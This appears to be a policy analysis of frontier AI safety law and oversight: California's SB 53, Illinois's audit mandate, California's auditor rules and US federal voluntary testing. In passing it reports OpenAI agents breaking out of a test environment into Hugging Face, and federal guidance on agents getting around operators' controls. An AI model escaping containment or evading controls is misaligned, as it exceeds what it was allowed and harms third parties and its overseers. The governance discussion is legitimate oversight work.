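| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially wrong, and was made in bad faith or was unreasonable | Internal results that contradict it, and messages showing who had seen them |

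The exception for honest mistakes protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Neither law specifies which side has to prove this. If an outside laboratory showed next year that Opus 5.5 could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, the CB-2 finding would be false. Anthropic could reply that it had relied on expert red teamers and that no better test existed. To defeat that defence, the attorney general would probably need evidence that Anthropic had ignored or left out an unfavourable internal result.

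The exception doesn't cover failure to follow a framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable. A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows why such a case could be hard to win. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating triggered extra safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it said the model lacked. It acknowledged that the framework's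 wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report.

If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would mainly have to show that the safeguards were missing, since OpenAI had announced the high rating. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess this, and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Outside tests like these could help show that OpenAI's proxies had missed something, but they couldn't show which safeguards the company had in place.

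The attorney general would need internal records for that, and a framework can help identify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by OpenAI to document reports to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. There should therefore be a record of how the group judged the model's autonomy, and if there isn't, OpenAI may have broken another part of its framework.

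SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a new power to inspect such records. The office would have to use its general investigative powers, or sue and obtain the documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant evidence. Neither state law gives developers a general duty to keep their test logs. They must keep the unredacted version of anything they redact for five years, but this doesn't cover documents they never published. The EU Code's record-keeping duty is broader.

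Employees may know what the records omit. SB 53 gives special whistleblower protections to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside that group who reports a skipped test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

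Attorneys general can also seek evidence under older laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General led a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In a letter sent on 4 August, the coalition alleged that OpenAI never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). An attorney general can make such an allegation without a frontier AI law, but a letter alone doesn't force the company to open its records.

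### A standard that the company can rewrite

SB 53 lets a company choose its own standards and methods, but requires it to follow the framework it has written (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This makes the company's voluntary promises legally binding only while they remain in the framework, so a company can avoid a violation by changing its framework first.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped one of its best-known promises, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

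If the pledge had been in Anthropic's legal framework, continuing to develop a model without adequate safeguards would have been a breach. After the revision, the same conduct would have been lawful, as long as Anthropic published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody in the state government has to approve such a change, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The ban on false statements covers the justification, so a company can't safely invent a reason, but it can give an honest one that safety researchers find unpersuasive.

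SB 53 would have treated a worse revision of Anthropic's policy the same way. This revision may have been sensible, because a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful competitor takes the lead, and Anthropic at least made the change openly.

The pledge may never have been enforceable. Anthropic could argue that breaking it would not have violated SB 53 unless the pledge was also in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company keeps for legal purposes. An attorney general would have to establish which document was the legal framework on the relevant day. Statements in the other document could still be misleading, but withdrawing a promise doesn't make an earlier statement of intent false.

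Smaller edits raise a similar problem because the duty to publish a justification applies only to a "material modification", which neither law defines. Anthropic called its change to the CB-2 wording a clarification, and OpenAI said the same of its explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company successfully presents a change as a clarification, it doesn't owe the public a new version or a reason. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure changes that companies don't announce. The 30-day period also seems to let a company release a model under a revised rule before the public can read the revision. A verifier should save a dated copy of the framework on the day of each release.

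The penalties also give companies a reason to write vaguely. "We will pause if the model passes this test" is easier to enforce than "we will take appropriate measures." OpenAI's appeal to ambiguity shows how unclear wording can help a company after a release. New York's requirement for detail works against this incentive, but a company can still describe a weak policy in detail.

A minimum standard would let companies change their safety policies, but not weaken them below a set level. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Senate bill from May 2026, would require the new office to set such a standard by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill went to a Senate committee. If it passed, the office would have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable and how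 to measure it, which the current laws leave to developers.

### The first year in California

Nobody can easily tell how many companies have complied with SB 53. The law requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, but it doesn't create a state register of either. Anthropic and OpenAI have published both. To get a full count, an outsider would have to identify every company the law covers, using compute figures that many developers don't disclose, and then search each company's website.

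The summaries of internal risks are harder still to check because California's public records law doesn't apply to them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to keep them secure and to review incident reports, but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will contain anonymised information about incidents but need not mention the summaries. The public may therefore never learn how detailed a developer's summaries are.

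Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies also have little guidance on what to put in these summaries. The paper proposes that developers disclose a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards around it and who oversees it. Disclosing capabilities alone wouldn't be enough, because a model with permission to change the company's training code poses a different risk from the same model answering staff questions.

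The Midas Project's allegation is the year's best-known complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no public lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. This could mean that companies have complied, that an investigation is confidential, or that nobody in the government has checked.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to build the expertise such checks require. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* describes a new AI oversight programme in his office. In the same interview, he mostly gave examples of consumer harm, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. Investigators can show such harm with a transcript, whereas a case about a safety framework may depend on whether a proxy test was good enough.

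Even a successful case might not cost the company much. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, although several violations could add up. The maximum under the EU AI Act is 3%. Bad publicity and having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than California's penalty.

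In a November 2026 study, Singer and colleagues treat several basic decisions about the law as unsettled: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The level of detail affects almost every case, since officials can't enforce a commitment if they can't tell exactly what it requires. Singer and colleagues also warn that California will have to respond to AI systems that fully automate AI research. Such a system could have large effects inside a company before any release, when the public has no transparency report and the state has only the confidential summary. At least one of the study's contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can interpret these summaries. One of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

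### Does disclosure produce enough evidence?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that governments face what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If a legislature acts too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits, it may expose society to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to provide evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

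Recent experience with testing supports this argument. If a 2025 law had required developers to stay below a certain time horizon, METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol would already make it difficult to apply. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also shows that publication can work quickly, since an outside group compared two OpenAI documents and identified a specific possible breach within about a week of the release.

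In its findings, California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardises the reports' headings but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so a regulator who reads two companies' reports may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

The argument that testing methods are immature also applies to only part of what a verifier needs to know. Nobody has a settled way to measure how much a model would help an expert team build a weapon, and a legislature would be unwise to invent one. But a verifier could use a company's records to check whether it ran the tests it described, which checkpoint it tested, and whether managers saw the results. Auditors make similar checks in other industries, and a state could require an independent check of these records without writing any particular model test into law.

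*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The law's first year fits this criticism, since the best-known allegation came from a watchdog group that had read the published documents but had no access to the company's records.

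State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor.

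## Compulsory audits in Illinois and the licensing of auditors

Illinois has enacted the kind of audit duty that California removed from SB 53. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. Apart from the audit requirement, the Act closely follows the Californian and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

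The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that becomes large enough after that date gets 90 days to comply. The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The public may therefore not see any results until late 2028 or 2029, by which time Anthropic will probably have replaced Claude Opus 5.5 several times.

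### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor could give a favourable report to a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the company had also promised in its framework to report it.

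The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it's less clear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture does. The Act also doesn't require a developer to change auditors, so an auditor can hope to be rehired every year.

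The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" plainly includes test logs and records of release decisions. It is less clear whether it includes the model itself, and the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that assessing a company's controls requires talking to the people who operate them, but would be wise to put access to both the model and staff in the contract.

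The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". If a framework promises 20 tests before a release and the company runs 19, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance if the missing test duplicated another, but the omission would be serious if it was the only test of whether the model could help with biological weapons. Readers will therefore learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict.

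The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't define these either, but auditors use the term for the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its staff follow the rules and to notice when they don't. The Act's one example is the appointment of senior people with enough authority to implement the requirements. Another would be a rule that nobody can release a model until someone outside the product team has approved its test results. To check this rule, an auditor could compare the approval and release times for several past models and look for cases where a manager overrode it. Assessing controls could be the most useful part of the audit, because a company may have complied this year only thanks to one conscientious employee.

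### Who sees the results

The developer gets the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act again lets the developer redact it first. Developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow.

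State officials therefore have no right under the Act to read the whole audit. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which implies that the state may sometimes hold one. The restriction matters most for claims like Anthropic's CB-2 finding. A developer would probably first redact the auditor's account of how the company tested whether its model could help people make novel weapons, and Illinois officials would then know no more about those tests than the public. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand this evidence.

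The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act doesn't require the auditor to keep its working papers, and the developer may forbid the auditor to take copies away. If someone questions an audit years later, the report may still exist after the evidence behind it is gone. The report will still name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and be signed by the lead auditor.

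A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general an account of where the company departed from its framework, written by someone who has read the company's records. California's attorney general gets no such account. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering the law, so Illinois has a way to fund staff who can understand the reports.

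### A weak framework, followed exactly

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous in biology if it scores above 90% on a multiple-choice test. Under the framework, the company runs the test once, on a checkpoint saved before training ends, and the head of research reviews the score before release. The framework also has a paragraph on each of the other subjects that the Act lists. The model scores 84%, the head of research approves the release, and the company publishes a summary stating that the model did not reach the threshold.

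The auditor compares the logs, the approval and the summary, and finds that they agree. It could properly report that the developer had substantially complied, that there were no material deviations and that the controls had worked. But it would not know whether a score of 90% on this test separates safe models from dangerous ones. Better prompting might have raised the score, the released version might be more capable than the one the company tested, and the model's filters might be easy to defeat. The Act calls for recommendations on ensuring compliance, not on strengthening the framework. An auditor could add its doubts anyway, but the developer would have no duty to act on them.

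The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to look beyond the framework. In the example, the company's published statement is true. If the company had told customers that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor could ask for the evidence and might find an internal red-team report that contradicts the claim. The claim would then violate Section 10, unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. The auditor has less to check when a company makes few specific claims about safety.

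If another company's framework required 40 tests, including expert red teaming of the final version, and the company skipped two but did the rest well, its audit report might list a material deviation. The report on the company with the multiple-choice test would list none. Anyone who compared the two companies by their audit summaries could prefer the one that knows less about its model. A verifier should therefore read the framework before the audit report and ask whether a company that followed the framework would have discovered the danger.

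A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed the bill and OpenAI has backed a narrower version, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story that appeared in Ya Libnan. An independent evaluator could find that the model in the example scores 95% with better prompting, but someone would still have to decide what score is too high.

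### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors and no authority that can bar a bad one. California has regulated auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, will ban unregistered auditors from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would include a check of compliance with SB 53, but probably not a test of a model's abilities, such as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

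To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name its auditing standards and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Applicants don't have to pass an examination, so registration is closer to a public listing than to a licence. Auditors must assign people with the necessary expertise to each job, but the state will probably learn of a violation only if somebody complains.

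The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. They exclude auditors with any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This wording is more likely than Illinois's to cover a joint business. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed a company's controls can't later audit them. They also can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material role there in the subject of the audit during that time.

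The rules are weaker for auditors who go to work for the company they audited. An earlier version of the bill banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bans individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer soon afterward. Licensed accountants don't have to follow the law's independence rules if they comply with those of their profession.

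| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| What the auditor must disclose about gaps | Its method and the nature of the information it reviewed | Anything in scope that it did not assess, and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Who receives the report | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The company under audit |
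| Who keeps the evidence | The developer keeps the report | The auditor keeps the report and supporting documents for at least ten years |
| Consequence for a bad auditor | None in the Act | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

California's duty to disclose gaps would help readers most. If a developer refuses to show an auditor its red-team transcripts and the gap is material, the auditor must say so in the report. Illinois requires only a description of what the auditor reviewed, so readers would have to notice the omission themselves. But under California's AB 1405, the report goes to the company and no one has to publish it, so the public may never see the disclosure.

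The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, may investigate when it receives a complaint. Before removing an auditor, it has to give notice and a chance to fix the problem. The US oversight board for financial auditors inspects audits routinely, but the law doesn't require the agency to do so. A bad audit that pleases the company might produce no complaint, though the law protects the auditor's employees if they report it.

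### A designation without a legal reward

The other law that Newsom signed, SB 813, creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Working groups will help the state choose standards and criteria. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after its designation.

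Under the early version of the bill, if someone sued over personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant rebutted this with evidence. Such a presumption could persuade companies to accept voluntary checks, but it could also protect a developer whose certificate rested on a weak test, and it would give companies a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The digest of the enacted law doesn't mention the presumption. A developer could still cite a favourable assessment as evidence of care, but a court would have no special reason to accept it.

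The legislature also dropped a proposed state commission that would have written two sets of standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes them as minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. These would have helped with the weak framework in the example, because an auditor could have compared it with a standard that the company had not written. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the remaining scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The law may improve the supply of qualified assessors, but it does not require developers to use them.

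### What Newsom's order changes

On 18 September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brings forward the work on both laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must open the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months before the deadline in AB 1405. The order can't change the date on which a statute begins to bind private auditors, so unregistered auditors can continue to work until 2029.

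The order also told the agency to study four possible changes to the law:

- verification organisations based inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, where they would conduct periodic audits
- independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- a broader definition of the incidents that companies must report, to include losses of control

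The agency's answer, published in November, goes beyond what the order asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the news agency Anadolu, reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

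These proposals would fix two of the main problems with the Illinois audit. A developer couldn't pass by following a framework weaker than the state's standards, and officials would see what the auditor saw. The panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and to be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or expertise (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. If the state assigned the work, an auditor would have less reason to fear losing it after a critical report, though the auditor would still need the company's cooperation.

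Under the proposal, officials could also use an auditor's findings to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. None of this is law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

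### The dispute over making audits compulsory

The first argument for mandatory audits is that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as part of a broader shift from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. A mandate also removes the disadvantage of volunteering for an audit, since competitors have to open their records too.

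LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Their support may mean that they want a common rule for the whole industry, or that the audit would be easy to pass. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that the audit duty remained contentious among some industry groups.

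Cost is one objection. Even Brundage and colleagues' higher estimate for a limited audit is about 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois duty covers. That seems affordable, although a company may also have to pay for computing and staff time. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. If an auditor had to buy those credits, its computing alone could cost as much as some entire audits. If the developer donates them, the auditor depends on the developer for computing as well as access to records. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

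Opponents can reply that even if one audit is affordable, developers may face several. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and Massachusetts could require three model evaluations a year on top of the annual audit in Illinois. States could reduce the burden by accepting each other's audits, as long as they require similar evidence.

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Illinois Act "describes a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to sample records and test controls, but few have much experience of frontier models. Organisations such as METR have that experience but are small. The Act allows the two to be combined, because an accounting firm can qualify by contracting with technical specialists.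 Supporters can also argue that a profession is unlikely to develop until companies have to hire auditors, and that a start date in 2028 leaves time for this. Only a few companies have enough revenue to need an audit, so Illinois may need a dozen good teams rather than a large industry. But if those teams all rely on the same few specialists, they will miss the same problems and have the same ties to developers.

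The main weakness in the case for the Illinois law concerns auditing standards. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a term that in the United States normally means standards for auditing financial statements. Opponents argue that AI safety has no settled equivalent. Supporters can answer that auditors don't need one to check a company's conduct, but they would need one to judge whether its model is safe.

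Illinois seems justified in requiring the more limited audit, provided that nobody presents it as a safety certificate. Skipped tests and ignored rules are real failures that outsiders currently have little chance of finding. The mandate will have been worth its modest cost if the first reports reveal deviations that nobody outside the companies had noticed. If every developer has "substantially complied" and the explanations are redacted, the critics will have a better case.

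Two larger states have so far chosen not to require audits. California dropped its planned audits to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly, and New York's amended RAISE Act does not require them either. Governor Hochul's complaint about unspecific obligations could apply to audits without settled standards, but she was objecting to the original bill as a whole, so it explains at most part of why New York has no audit requirement.

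### If Congress acts

Under Section 17 of its Act, Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer may follow instead of the state's rules. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits and incident reports that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A federal law that relied on published documents alone would therefore not qualify.

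Congress could also override the state's audit duty without creating an equivalent. Federal proposals on independent audits include the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, but no federal audit duty existed when Newsom released his recommendations in November. He asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Illinois could continue its audits under a federal law that set only a minimum, but a law that barred states from adding requirements could end the audits before the first report appeared.

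## Federal executive orders and voluntary testing in the United States

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to prove their models are safe, so presidents have used executive orders. The current one, Executive Order 14409, invites developers to let the government test how well their models can hack. Developers can decline, and the public sees neither the standard nor the results. But in June 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model and asked OpenAI to limit a release. A company considering refusing a voluntary test therefore has to take into account what else the government could do.

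### A reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report large training runs and the results of their red-team tests. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure that state laws now use. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents some control over private industry for national defence. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* describes the order as requiring companies to provide the government with their safety measures.

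Officials could compare these reports with what a company told the public. But the order set no maximum level of risk for a model, so a company could report a bad result and still comply.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that federal policy appears to have shifted since then from AI safety concerns, such as whether models act on human values, towards security threats such as cyberattacks.

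### What Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites only the president's general authority, with no statute comparable to the Defense Production Act. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
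2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

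The designation depends entirely on cyber capability, so a fairly small model that is very good at breaking into networks could qualify even though a much larger one might not. Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Claude Opus 5.5 concerns biological and chemical weapons, so this procedure would not examine that finding even if the NSA designated the model.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a single day would still comply. A month is probably enough to run a model through simulated networks like those of the UK's AI Security Institute, but it would be too short for a trial with people like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

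The order does not specify what "access" includes. It covers confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, but not which checkpoint the testers get or whether they get it without safeguards. It also sets no pass mark, and nothing in Section 3 allows the government to delay a model's release if the tests show that it is dangerous.

Section 3 may not be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency that wanted to license frontier models would need another legal basis. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law, so companies remain subject to older statutes. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if it disputed its designation or if officials were still testing on the 31st day.

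The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target, a problem private auditors also have. The order provides no new money and depends on existing appropriations.

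### What the government's testers examine and publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing frontier models before the order. It is the federal government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo, and works under agreements with developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

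In late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its UK counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development. Because CAISI has tested models on biology as well as hacking, it is a more natural choice than the NSA to check a claim like CB-2.

Those publications were voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

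CAISI still publishes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a document from October with ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The document contains no findings about particular models, but developers can use it to plan for incidents, and auditors could check a company's procedures against it.

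CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is very small for its job and about an eighth of the UK institute's. METR, which has no official powers, has funding commitments for several times CAISI's budget. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at their second assurance level, with nothing left for CAISI's other work.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the institute that contains CAISI has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center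 more money and influence. Outsiders could judge these views better if CAISI published its results, because they currently can't tell whether a finding has been suppressed or is just unfinished.

The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

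### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework required by Order 14409 was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff presented it to companies the next day. According to three people familiar with the discussions, cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would get the details.

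Five weeks later, the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", which could be true whether the NSA found Astra harmless, found it alarming, or ran out of time. Unless a company also discloses the test conditions and officials' conclusions, the public learns only that it cooperated.

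The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites two people with knowledge of the August meeting who said Trump's advisers told companies that the government would not test these models for now.

Order 14409 does not exempt open-weight models. Leaving them out of testing is hard to justify on safety grounds. After release, a test result could change little, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already copied, and users can strip out the safeguards. Nvidia belongs to a group of companies that opposes early restrictions on open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that these models improve security and speed up innovation. A voluntary test, however, would not restrict them. Limited time may have given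 officials a practical reason to start with the strongest closed models, but they have not published one.

### Export controls and the June restrictions

In mid-June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an already released frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gao reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take two models offline, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two accounts differ on the number of models, and the use of export controls is less certain because only Gao reports it.

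Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, not sales to Americans. But a developer that serves customers over the internet may be unable to reliably separate foreign users from domestic ones, and might then have to shut a model off for everyone. This could explain why an export rule took these models off the market altogether.

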